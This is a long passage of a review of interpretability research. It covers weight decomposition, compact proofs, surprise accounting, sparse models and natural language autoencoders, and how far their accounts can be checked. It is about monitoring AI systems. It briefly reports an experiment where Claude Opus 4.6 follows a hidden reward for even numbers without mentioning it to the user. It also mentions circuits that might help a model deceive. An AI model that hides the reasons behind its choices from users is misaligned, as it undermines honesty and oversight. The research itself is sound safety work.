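An experimenter can intervene on earlier signals to find out which of them affect the Arabic feature, but not how the network combines them. The network combines them using its weights, the fixed numbers by which it multiplies its activations. Some researchers argue that an explanation should end only when it reaches the weights. Goodfire, an interpretability research company, points out that reading a model's activations does not immediately explain the computations that produced them. Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq have argued that patterns in activations may come from the data and not from the network.

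Reaching the weights is easy, since the full trace of a run ends there too, but reaching them with a description short enough to be useful is much harder. Olah and colleagues produced such a description for the curve detectors in InceptionV1, but in a language model a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. Researchers have tried to separate these contributions, to prove things about the weights as they stand, and to train networks whose weights are easier to read.

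### Splitting the weights into components

*Parameter decomposition* divides a network's weights into components, each of which is supposed to be one mechanism. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). They write all the weights as one long list of numbers, θ, and look for components P₁, P₂, … of the same length that meet three conditions:

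1. *Faithfulness*: the components add up to θ.
2. *Minimality*: on any one input, as few components as possible are enough to reproduce the network's output.
3. *Simplicity*: each component uses as little machinery as possible, measured by the ranks of its matrices. A matrix of rank one takes a single weighted sum of its inputs and sends multiples of that sum to its outputs. A matrix of rank two does this with two sums.

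The third condition prevents the whole network from counting as a single component. Without the first, the components might produce the right outputs by a different computation from the network's, as a replacement model can.

The network of three hidden units shows what a decomposition looks like. Its weights from x1, x2 and x3 are (1, 1, 0) for h1, (1, 1, 0) for h2 and (0, 0, 1) for h3. Two components of rank one add up to this matrix. Component A adds x1 and x2 and sends the sum to both h1 and h2, and component B sends x3 to h3. B never affects the output, so an explanation can leave it out. A is the count from the counting account. We could split A into one part for x1 and another for x2, but then 110 and 111 would need two components instead of one. (The −1 in h2 is a constant, and APD leaves constants undivided.)

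Nobody can test every combination of components in a larger network, so APD estimates how much each component matters from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the weights. On each batch of inputs, it reruns the network with only the most influential components and trains them to reproduce the original output. The training also penalises any difference between θ and the sum of the components. To keep the matrices' rank low, it penalises their singular values as a stand-in for rank.

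### What the methods recovered in toy networks

Braun and colleagues first tried APD on a toy model of superposition that stores five properties in two dimensions. They expected APD to find one component for each of the five columns of the model's weight matrix, and it did. The components had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the true columns, where 1 means the same direction, but were about 11% too short. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to break up a matrix, could have found at most two components, because the matrix has rank two.

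Next, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs. The network spread each function over several neurons, and APD found a component for each of the 100 functions. When they removed half the components but kept the ones for the current input, the output barely changed, but it changed a great deal when they removed those as well. APD also worked when they divided the 50 neurons between two layers, although more of the components then covered two functions.

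APD relies on gradients, which are often a poor guide to causal importance, and it requires researchers to guess in advance how many components an input needs. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduces SPD, a method that avoids both problems. SPD breaks each weight matrix into rank-one *subcomponents* and trains small extra networks to predict each subcomponent's *causal importance*, g, on each input. If g is 0, we should be able to remove any amount of the subcomponent without changing the output, and if g is 1, we have to keep all of it. During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and penalises any change in the output, while another penalty pushes g towards 0.

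The small network shows why partial removal matters. Component A is important on the input 110, because if we halve it, h1 falls to 1, h2 falls to 0 and the output rises from 0 to 1. If we remove A completely, the output stays at the correct value of 0, but only by coincidence, so that test alone would make A look unnecessary.

In the toy models of superposition, SPD matched the true directions to three decimal places and got the lengths right to within about 3%. But it disagreed with APD about the network with 50 neurons. APD had divided the weights leading out of the neurons into 100 components, roughly one per function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that act together as a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues had been unsure which answer to expect. They now think SPD is right and that APD went wrong because of a badly chosen setting. Yet SPD also produces roughly one subcomponent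 per function if its penalty on g is too high. What counts as a mechanism can therefore depend on the settings, and in a language model researchers have much less theory to check the answer against.

### A language model with 67 million parameters

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a four-layer language model that they had trained themselves. It has 67 million parameters, about 28 million of which are in the 24 matrices they decomposed. They call the new method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, and train it on a weighted sum of five losses:

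- The *stochastic reconstruction* loss penalises changes in the output when the method removes random amounts of the unimportant subcomponents.
- The *adversarial reconstruction* loss does the same for the amounts that do the most damage, which the method searches for.
- The *importance* loss keeps the number of important subcomponents on each input small.
- The *frequency* loss penalises subcomponents that are important on many inputs, to discourage a single subcomponent from doing several unrelated jobs.
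- The last loss shrinks whatever remains when we subtract the subcomponents from the original weights.

VPD searches for damaging removals so that it can catch subcomponents that cancel each other out. Suppose two subcomponents push the output in opposite directions by the same amount. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes everything unimportant at once would allow both to be labeled unimportant. Removing only one changes the output, so VPD has to count both as important.

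About 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents ended up in use, and on average 205 of them mattered for any one token. The original model's loss on new text was 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with every subcomponent switched on, but it rose to 2.94 with only the important ones. This is a large drop in quality, since the original model had reached that loss after about 12% of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues compare this result with an earlier SAE that had 16 million entries and replaced a single layer of GPT-4, for which the corresponding figure was 10%.

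The decomposition was also fragile. They measured how far the model's predictions moved from the originals using the KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions. It reached 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging removals and 25 after 160 steps. They argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but they define a faithful decomposition as one in which any combination of unimportant parts can be removed without damage. This decomposition meets that definition only when the search for damaging removals is weak.

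VPD seems to avoid one problem with SAEs and transcoders, which tend to split broad features into narrower ones as their dictionaries grow. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The transcoders they trained for comparison used almost all their entries. A subcomponent that served only a few inputs would cause errors whenever the random or adversarial tests switched it on for other inputs.

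The most useful results concern attention, the operation by which a language model moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The graph that led from Dallas to Austin took the attention pattern as given. VPD breaks it down. For each pair of tokens, a model computes a score that determines how much the later token draws on the earlier one, and apart from the small leftover in the weights this score is a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

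score = Σ (aᵢ × sᵢⱼ × bⱼ)

Here aᵢ measures how strongly the later token activates subcomponent i of one matrix, and bⱼ measures how strongly the earlier token activates subcomponent j of another. The number sᵢⱼ depends only on the weights and the distance between the two tokens.

One pair of subcomponents accounted for much of the attention to recent tokens. The pair's weights are spread across several *attention heads*, the parallel units that most earlier studies examined one at a time. Removing one member of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most of the comparable subcomponents had little effect. Another pair helps detect phrases like "it is". One member responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and the other to the word "it". Neither can detect the phrase alone, so the explanation can end with these two parts, whereas naming an "it is" feature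 would leave the detection unexplained.

### Scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

Researchers can list components without understanding them. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing understanding by using an explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. A program called a verifier takes the network's weights and the explanation, and returns the bound. The explanation scores well if the bound is *tight* (close to the true accuracy) and the proof is *compact* (takes little computation).

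The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. This *brute-force proof* gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but the number of inputs quickly becomes too large to check. Gross and colleagues studied small networks that find the largest of K numbers. If each number can take 64 values, there are about 16.8 million inputs for K = 4 and more than a billion for K = 5. Someone who knows how the network finds the largest number may be able to check many inputs in one step.

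The same trade-off appears in the network of three hidden units:

| What the proof uses | Cases to check | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (brute force) | 8 | 100% |
| x3 has no effect on the output | 4 | 100% |
| The output depends only on the count of x1 and x2 | 3 | 100% |
| h2 is 0 when the count is 0 or 1 | 2 | 75% |

The last proof leaves out 110 and 111, and a guarantee has to treat unproven cases as errors.

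A false explanation does badly on this test. The invented story about two detectors predicts every output correctly, but a verifier that looked for them in the weights would not find them and could guarantee nothing. Gross and colleagues report that they could grade how faithful an explanation was by the tightness of the bound. They also found preliminary evidence that understanding a network shortens the proof. The test is independent because the verifier checks the explanation against the weights, and the researcher cannot choose favourable examples.

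Such a test is useful when explanations conflict. Two teams had published explanations of how networks learn the same task in group theory, a branch of algebra. Each explanation looked valid, but their mechanisms were inconsistent with each other. Wilson Wu and colleagues examined this case in 2024 as part of the work on compact proofs.

Gross and colleagues worked with one-layer networks on a toy task. They could not shorten the part of the proof about what information attention moves, and their proofs gave them no new insight into the networks. Their main obstacle was the accumulation of small, patternless errors. Suppose an explanation ignores 100 effects, each of which changes a score by at most 0.01. If their signs are random, they will typically add up to about 0.1. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all have the same sign and add up to 1. If the right answer scores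 0.5 higher than the next best, the proof fails even though the network is almost certainly correct.

### Counting surprise in bits

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, wants explanations that are less strict than proofs. A *heuristic explanation* estimates what a network will do from its weights, and may treat small errors as independent until someone finds a reason not to. Gross and colleagues suggest relaxing the standard of proof in this way to get around the obstacle they met.

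Without proof, ARC needs another way to tell good explanations from bad ones, and has proposed *surprise accounting*. The surprise of an event to which we gave probability p is −log₂ p bits, so a fair coin landing heads has one bit of surprise. The total for an explanation is the number of bits in the explanation plus the surprise that remains once we accept it. A good explanation lowers this total, so it must contain fewer bits than the surprise it removes.

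Suppose we know nothing about the network of three hidden units and treat each of its eight outputs as a coin toss. Then the fact that all eight match "exactly one" carries eight bits of surprise. A list of the eight outputs would remove that surprise, but the list itself takes eight bits to write down. Naming an "exactly one" feature is no better, because we would still have to say on which inputs it is active. By this measure, a circular explanation is at least as long, in bits, as the surprise it removes.

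Now suppose we state that h3 has a weight of zero in the output. If each weight could have been any whole number from −2 to 2, this adds log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. It removes four bits, because the outputs for x3 = 1 must repeat those for x3 = 0, so the total falls from 8 to 6.3. We could also state that x1 and x2 have equal weights in both h1 and h2. This adds another 4.6 bits and removes only one, since it implies only that 01 and 10 give the same output. The observation is true, but with so little to explain, it adds more bits than it removes. It would remove more than it adds if x1 and x2 could each take a hundred values.

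ARC set out its position in 2026 in *Returning to ARC*, an essay by its executive director. ARC plans to find explanations of why a network behaves well in training, use them to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and then train against the bad behaviour they predict. The essay describes this as two bets. The first is that everything a computer does has a good explanation. For example, if simulated billiard balls keep gathering on one side of the table, someone will eventually work out why. The director thinks this is very likely true of neural networks too, although nobody can currently predict how often GPT-5.6 will solve randomly generated maths problems without running it.

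The second bet is that explaining a behaviour isn't much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found and reliably explained thousands of surprising patterns by hand. Training now finds far more complicated behaviours automatically, so perhaps a similar search could find the explanations. The director thinks this is less than 50% likely. The search would also need a score to optimise. Training uses the network's loss, but ARC hasn't yet found an equivalent for explanations that works on large networks.

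In the essay, ARC's director estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. The director also thinks that if the approach fails, ARC may well find out within six to twelve months. The essay reports no explanation of a large model.

### Training a network with few weights

Training a network to be understandable may be easier than decomposing an ordinary one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each unit has few connections and a circuit is easier to trace. The smallest circuits they found that could do each of several simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary *dense* models with a similar loss. Removing only a task's circuit severely damaged performance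 on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, and that this is not true of dense models, including Pythia-70m. The zero weights need no explanation, since a missing connection does nothing.

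These models are less capable, and the 2026 study says only that they retain "some" ability to model language. The figure of 16 does not reflect the reduced capability either, because Gao and colleagues compared models with similar loss, not models of the same size. The circuits they found also belong to the sparse model. To learn about a dense model, they train a sparse one alongside it with *bridges*, linear maps that convert each model's activations into the other's, so that text can pass through a mixture of layers from both. This is stricter than matching outputs, but the sparse model is still a replacement model, and someone has to show that its circuits exist in the original.

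### Comparing the approaches by their virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of a mechanistic explanation left open what makes one explanation better than another. They answer this in a second paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025). Their *Explanatory Virtues Framework* collects, from four accounts in the philosophy of science, the properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They include:

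- *Accuracy*, the probability that the explanation gives to the data used to develop it.
- *Fruitfulness*, the probability it gives to new data.
- *Simplicity*, which could mean few entities, a short description or a short program.
- *Co-explanation*, the extent to which it predicts observations together better than it predicts each one separately. If an explanation says only that two outputs will be equal, then each has a probability of ½ of being 1, but the chance that both are 1 is ½ and not ¼. That is a gain of one bit.
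- Being *hard to vary*, which means that small changes to the explanation make it less accurate or more complicated. Formally, it is a local maximum of log(accuracy) minus complexity.
- *Lawfulness*, an appeal to general principles about networks.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the framework to compare compact proofs with three other methods, including SAEs and circuits. SAE explanations are easy to vary because researchers can keep enlarging the dictionary and because some entries have little effect on the output. Circuits are causal and testable, but researchers usually study them one task at a time and learn little about how they relate to each other. Compact proofs do well on more of the virtues because they directly reward accuracy and simplicity and usually need a causal explanation to guarantee anything.

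The framework extends to the other approaches. VPD's subcomponents are harder to vary than an SAE's entries, because VPD used the same number of them when given extra capacity, but the disagreement between APD and SPD counts against parameter decomposition as a whole. The same subcomponents serve many inputs, which helps with co-explanation, whereas Gao and colleagues extract a separate circuit for each task. Surprise accounting combines accuracy and simplicity in one number, but ARC has not yet shown that anyone can compute it for a large network. None of these results establishes a law about networks in general.

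### Whether anyone could read the result

An explanation can end in the weights and still be too long to read. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie raised this objection with Bushnaq in a 2023 public debate, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*. He pointed to the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to complete a sentence with the right name. The published description covers only the choice between two names, yet it is huge and doesn't account for all of the model's performance. He added that some of what a chess program knows may be memorised endgames, which might have no short description.

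Bushnaq replied that networks work on examples they have never seen. A polynomial with 175 billion terms, as many as GPT-3 has parameters, could be fitted to the training text but would fail on anything new. He argued that GPT-3 succeeds on new text because it has learned an algorithm that can be described in far less space than its weights. He agreed that networks also store facts, but thought researchers could treat those parts as a database and concentrate on how the network looks things up.

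This is a good reason to expect a shorter description, but not necessarily one that a person could read. A description of GPT-3 a hundred times shorter than its weights would still contain 1.75 billion numbers. In VPD, each subcomponent consists of two lists that together contain at least 1,536 numbers, so the 10,000 subcomponents in use contain at least 15 million, compared with 28 million in the original matrices. The decomposition of the whole model may therefore not be much shorter than the weights. The description of what the model does on a single token is much shorter, because it needs only about 2% of the subcomponents.

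ARC's researchers can partly avoid this objection, because a program could use an explanation to estimate a model's behaviour without anyone reading it, just as a verifier can check a proof that nobody has read. Such an explanation would be enough for someone who wants a guarantee, but not for someone who wants to know how the network recognises Arabic.

### Labels and the question of a true decomposition

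Subcomponents also need labels. They are defined by their weights, so their definitions don't depend on what activates them. But when Bushnaq and colleagues write that one of them responds to forms of "to be", they are generalising from examples, as researchers do with SAEs. Their automatic labelling missed two subcomponents that mainly respond to a token's position near the start of a text. Others seemed to have two unrelated functions, depending on whether their input was positive or negative. In another test, a language model was given several passages that activated a subcomponent and one that did not, and had to pick out the one that did not. It did about as well with VPD's subcomponents as with the entries of ordinary transcoders, so decomposing the weights has not made labelling easier.

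A defender can answer that labels matter less here, since the weights specify what each subcomponent does with its input. If so, researchers should be able to predict what happens when they change a subcomponent. As a proof of concept, Bushnaq and colleagues edited by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions. In a small hackathon project, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a researcher used the labels to decide which subcomponents of the same model to train. Performance improved after the researcher switched to the only subcomponent whose label mentioned German and nothing else, which is encouraging but only a single case.

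There may also be no uniquely correct set of components. Requiring them to add up to the original weights rules out very little, because we can split any matrix into a sum in infinitely many ways. The choice depends on what counts as few and simple, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they are not confident that their losses are the best ones. In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Filan asked Sharkey, one of the method's developers, whether it finds components that are really there or just a convenient description. Sharkey had not made up his mind. He said that even for a network someone designed by hand, we may prefer the designer's explanation only because it uses fewer and simpler parts than the alternatives.

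### Scale

In their post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers describe parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. One reader doubted this because the method looks for parts that matter on only a few tokens, while the circuits we most need to understand, such as any that help a model deceive people, might be active on many. One of the researchers replied that VPD had found the pair of parts that directs attention to recent tokens, even though each matters on more than 96% of tokens. He expected trouble only if a layer had several circuits that were all active on every token. In theory the method should separate two circuits that are active slightly less often, but he did not know whether it would in practice.

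A model with a trillion parameters is about 15,000 times larger than the one they decomposed. Compact proofs are even further from working at that scale. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that nobody yet knows how to get an informative bound for a much larger model, where superposition adds noise. Researchers who work with features have traced circuits in commercial models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they haven't explained the original weights.

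## The case for letting models explain themselves, and whether their accounts can be checked

Tracing a circuit takes a lot of work for each prompt, and decomposing the weights produces long explanations that are hard to label. But a language model already works with its own activations and can write, so some researchers train models to describe their own internal states. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this "introspective interpretability" in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*.

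Asking a model for its reasons only starts a new computation, so in newer methods researchers insert an internal state directly into the model that will describe it.

### Training a model to explain itself

Li and colleagues tested what they call the *privileged access hypothesis*, that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. The *target* is the model they want to explain, and the *explainer* is the model they train to explain it. In the self-explaining case, the explainer starts as a copy of the target and they train only the copy, so this isn't strictly self-explanation.

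They trained explainers on three kinds of question:

- What text activates a given direction? If a direction responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names".
- How would a patch change the output? The target completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The explainer has to predict whether the answer changes when experimenters copy in an activation from a run on "Rome is the capital of", and what it changes to.
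- How would removing part of the input change the output? The input here is a multiple-choice question followed by a hint such as "Hint: B", and the explainer has to predict the target's answer without the hint.

For the first question, Li and colleagues used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as the target and took directions from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They inserted each direction into the explainer where a word would normally enter, and trained it to write the direction's published label. They then tested it on unseen SAE directions, using another language model to compare its descriptions with the published labels. They also tested it on whole activations, which have no labels, by having a simulator model read each description and predict how well other activations would match the one described. The score for this test is the correlation between the predictions and the real values. Both scores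 in the table are out of 100.

| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Agreement with labels | Score on whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with converted activations | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training direction | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

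The target model explained itself better than Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-70B explained it, even though the Llama model is nearly nine times as large. It also needed fewer examples. After training on 0.8% of the labelled directions, it had reached 71% of its final agreement with the labels, compared with 35% for Qwen3-8B.

But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model from the same family, did about as well as the target. Li and colleagues suggest that performance depends on how similar the two models' activations are. The larger Llama did much better when they first trained a map to convert the target's activations into the larger model's format. The target's advantage therefore seems to come from this similarity rather than from the fact that it is explaining itself.

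The other two questions gave similar results with Qwen3-8B as the target. A trained copy of Qwen predicted the outcome of a patch exactly in 64.0% of cases, and a trained Llama did so in 54.1%. For hints, the figures were 83.4% and 58.1%. Without training, Qwen scored 5.0% on patches and 8.9% on hints. It predicted a changed answer in only 8.6% of the hint cases, although removing the hint changed the answer in about half of them. A copy of Qwen may not need access to internal states to predict the effect of a hint, because it can see the question and work out what it would answer itself.

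### Where the right answers came from

An existing interpretability method supplied the correct answers for each kind of question. For patches and hints, that method was an experiment on the target model, so anyone can check the explainer's predictions by running the experiment.

The labels are a weaker standard, because another language model wrote them after looking at examples. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that had scored zero for agreement with the labels, and blamed the explainer for about 27% of them and poor labels for more than 40%. One direction responds to phrases such as "rather than" and "not", but its published label is about technical terms for computation. The trained explainer described it more accurately, as marking comparisons or contrasts. An explainer can therefore improve on some of the labels it learned from, but researchers could only discover this by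 going back to the examples.

Even a perfect label only describes what activates a direction, so a model that learns to write such labels learns to give explanations like "Arabic text" and nothing more. Li and colleagues present these descriptions as a quick complement to other methods and say people should always validate them with more rigorous techniques when the stakes are high.

### From an activation to text and back

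*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), a method Anthropic developed to work without labels. An NLA turns an activation into a paragraph of English and then tries to rebuild the activation from the paragraph alone.

1. Researchers run the target on a text and record the activation h at one token and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
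2. The *verbaliser*, which starts as a copy of the target, receives a fixed prompt with h in place of one of the words. It writes a description z, made up of four or five short passages.
3. The *reconstructor*, a copy of the target that ends at the same layer, reads z without seeing h. It multiplies its own final activation by a learned matrix and adds a learned vector, and the result is its guess, ĥ.
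4. Training lowers the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to smaller errors.

This objective doesn't require z to be true, or even readable. The two models could invent a code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this in two ways. First, they give both models a *warm start*. They cut off passages of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write down what a language model must be "thinking about" there. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries. Second, later training penalises the verbaliser for moving too far from how it wrote after the warm start, as measured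 by the KL divergence between the two versions' next-word probabilities.

The *fraction of variance explained* measures the quality of the reconstruction. It is 1 minus the ratio of the NLA's error to the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The warm start alone gave about 0.3 to 0.4, and the fully trained NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

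### Editing a description

A high score means the text carries much of the information in the activation. To test whether the model uses what the text describes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited descriptions and used them to steer the model. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model normally follows with a line ending in "rabbit". At the end of the first line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit several times.

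The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activation at the end of the line. With enough steering, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat.

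The word "mouse" was in the edited text, so the steering might have just made the model more likely to write about mice. Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asks for a random odd number, but a system prompt says that even numbers earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gives an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often. The edit didn't mention which number to choose, so this is better evidence that the state affects the decision. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

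Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested individual claims by deleting them from descriptions and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones. Among false claims, deleting those related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. The differences were noisy, and they conclude that the reconstructor is only a weak check on individual claims.

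The case for letting models explain themselves would need to be strong, because many of the claims in their accounts are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a forum post on a research project from summer 2026, reports how often claims from Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Opus 4.6 were right. Claims about themes were right 64% of the time, compared with 28% for named people and things and 24% for details. For a passage about Korean history, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

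### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld have a more basic objection, which would apply even if every claim about the input were true. The reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a description that identifies it, even if the description leaves out what the activation does. They imagine an NLA describing a state as one that responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adding that this is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part of this description identifies the state, and the second characterises its role.

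Suppose the reconstructor can rebuild the state from the words alone. Then the description scores just as well if we delete the clause about bad news, or replace it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. Yet only the original description explains the state, since the shortened version omits the state's role and the altered one gets it wrong. If the clause does affect the reconstruction, it improves the score when its wording moves ĥ closer to h, and a false clause can do that too.

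An experimenter could distinguish between the descriptions by suppressing the state while the model writes a rejection letter. If the state softens bad news, the letter should become blunter. If it estimates social class, the letter should depend less on clues about who the reader is. The description without a second clause predicts neither result.

In the network of three hidden units, the input 011 produces the hidden activation (1, 0, 1). Suppose a verbaliser writes: "Exactly one of x1 and x2 is on, x3 is on, and the network is using x3 to raise its output." The first two clauses are enough to rebuild (1, 0, 1) perfectly. The last clause is false, because the output gives h3 a weight of zero. If we changed that weight to 1, the clause would become true, but the activation and the reconstruction score would stay the same, because neither depends on what happens after the activation. In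 a real NLA, the reconstructor doesn't even have copies of the later layers.

Some claims about the future can still affect the score. A language model's activation may contain a plan, such as the rhyme with "rabbit", and a description that mentions the plan will then make the activation easier to reconstruct. Šekrst and Geld accept that the word "rabbit" affected the reconstruction. They argue that the word improves the score by leading to the right region of activation space, and that the researchers had to steer the model to find out what the state does there. They add that the deletion test covered only claims about the input text, so it provides no evidence about claims such as the one about softening bad news.

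Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that an NLA describes what one activation contains and cannot currently show what algorithm the model uses. Hao's *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes a related tool that would describe what happens between one layer and a later one. This would come closer to showing what a state does, but the tool is at an early stage.

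### How much of the text the score depends on

Later experiments show that a description can contain a false claim and still score well. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the reconstructor of one released NLA as a stand-in for a human reader. The reconstructor turned several candidate descriptions into activations, and the test selected the description whose activation was closest to the real one. It selected the correct description in all 320 comparisons when the alternatives described activations from other conversations, but only 60.2% of the time when the alternatives differed from the correct description by a single false claim. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, the second result is hardly distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance.

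The test is small, and it treats the NLA's own description as true, although such descriptions often contain mistakes. But it used claims that anyone could check against the conversation, which should be the easiest kind. Denamganaï attributes the result to the training objective, which never compares a description with a false alternative. The obvious remedy is to add such comparisons to the training.

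Dingeto (2026, *Train the Model, Not the Reader*) took 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B and replaced each with a false alternative. The reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. This figure is a lower bound because the test is insensitive. A control recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, the NLA's score held up under paraphrasing and collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the gist of the description. Probes also recovered specific facts from the activations much less accurately than the gist, so the verbaliser may often be adding details that the activation doesn't contain.

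*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes two NLAs trained for Qwen2.5-7B with the same code. For one of them, the researchers asked Claude to make every statement in the warm-start summaries false.

| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Accurate claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
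| Accurate claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although more than 99% of its claims were false. The researchers suggest that a little true information may be enough to reconstruct them. Claude's false summaries still usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and an NLA trained only on the last paragraph of each normal summary reached 0.67. Alternatively, the false claims may have varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn to decode.

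When the researchers ended every summary with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, the verbaliser dropped the sentence within 100 training steps. So the training objective discourages text that doesn't help reconstruction, but not false text that carries information. These experiments used a small model and little data, and the claims made by Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 were far more accurate. But that NLA explained a smaller fraction of the variance (0.61), so its greater accuracy can't be due to better reconstruction.

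One remedy is to evaluate the verbaliser's output with a model that isn't trained alongside it. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the source text from an activation, then evaluates the reconstruction with a separate, fixed question-answering model. Its method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist and up to 9.3 points more of the details than the best earlier method tested. This is a more independent check on what an activation retains from the input, but it doesn't test what the model does with that information.

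### Conditions for accepting a description

Šekrst and Geld propose three conditions for using an NLA's description as evidence. One of these, *independence*, requires a check that could show the description to be wrong and that the verbaliser could not have learned to pass during training. Researchers would sample the claims about what states do, derive predictions from them, and test the predictions by intervening on the model. They would then give each claim credit in proportion to how many of its predictions came true.

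*Reference* requires the description to be about the state, not merely caused by it. Smoke is caused by fire, but it can't be mistaken about fire the way a person who shouts "Fire!" can. The activation causes an NLA's description, but the fixed prompt, Claude's summaries and the penalty on changes in style also affect its wording. Even a reliable cause may not settle what a state stands for. A state that is equally active for Dallas, Houston and El Paso might stand for Texas, those three cities or large cities in the southern United States. Šekrst and Geld therefore want NLAs to report the identifying and characterising parts of a description in separate fields, so that readers can see which part the score supports.

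Under the *stakes* condition, the standard of evidence should rise with the harm a mistake could do. Someone looking for ideas may need only the NLA's error rate and the separate fields. In a safety audit, a claim about what a state does should pass an intervention test before auditors record it. Šekrst and Geld also want users to treat the error rate on checkable claims as a minimum for the uncheckable ones. This is a sensible precaution, although nobody has measured whether claims about a model's processing are wrong more often than claims about its input.

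They suggest an easy way to run the tests, based on the rhyme experiment. A researcher edits one clause of a description and runs both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score never supported the clause, and she marks it as unverified. If it does change, she steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and checks whether the model behaves as the clause predicts.

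This would catch the clause about x3 in the small network, since replacing "raise" with "lower" wouldn't change the reconstruction. But the results will often be hard to interpret. If the steering fails, the clause may be false, the reconstruction may be poor, or the NLA may read the wrong layer. When the researchers replaced Opus 4.6's activation at the end of the line with one rebuilt from the "mouse" description, the rhyme didn't change. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where they used the layer that earlier research had linked to planning.

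A successful result can also have more than one explanation. Šekrst and Geld point out that the difference between "rewarded" and "penalised" may affect the model much like a new instruction. The experiment would then show that the state affects the choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or something else.

### Whether confirmation is missing where it matters

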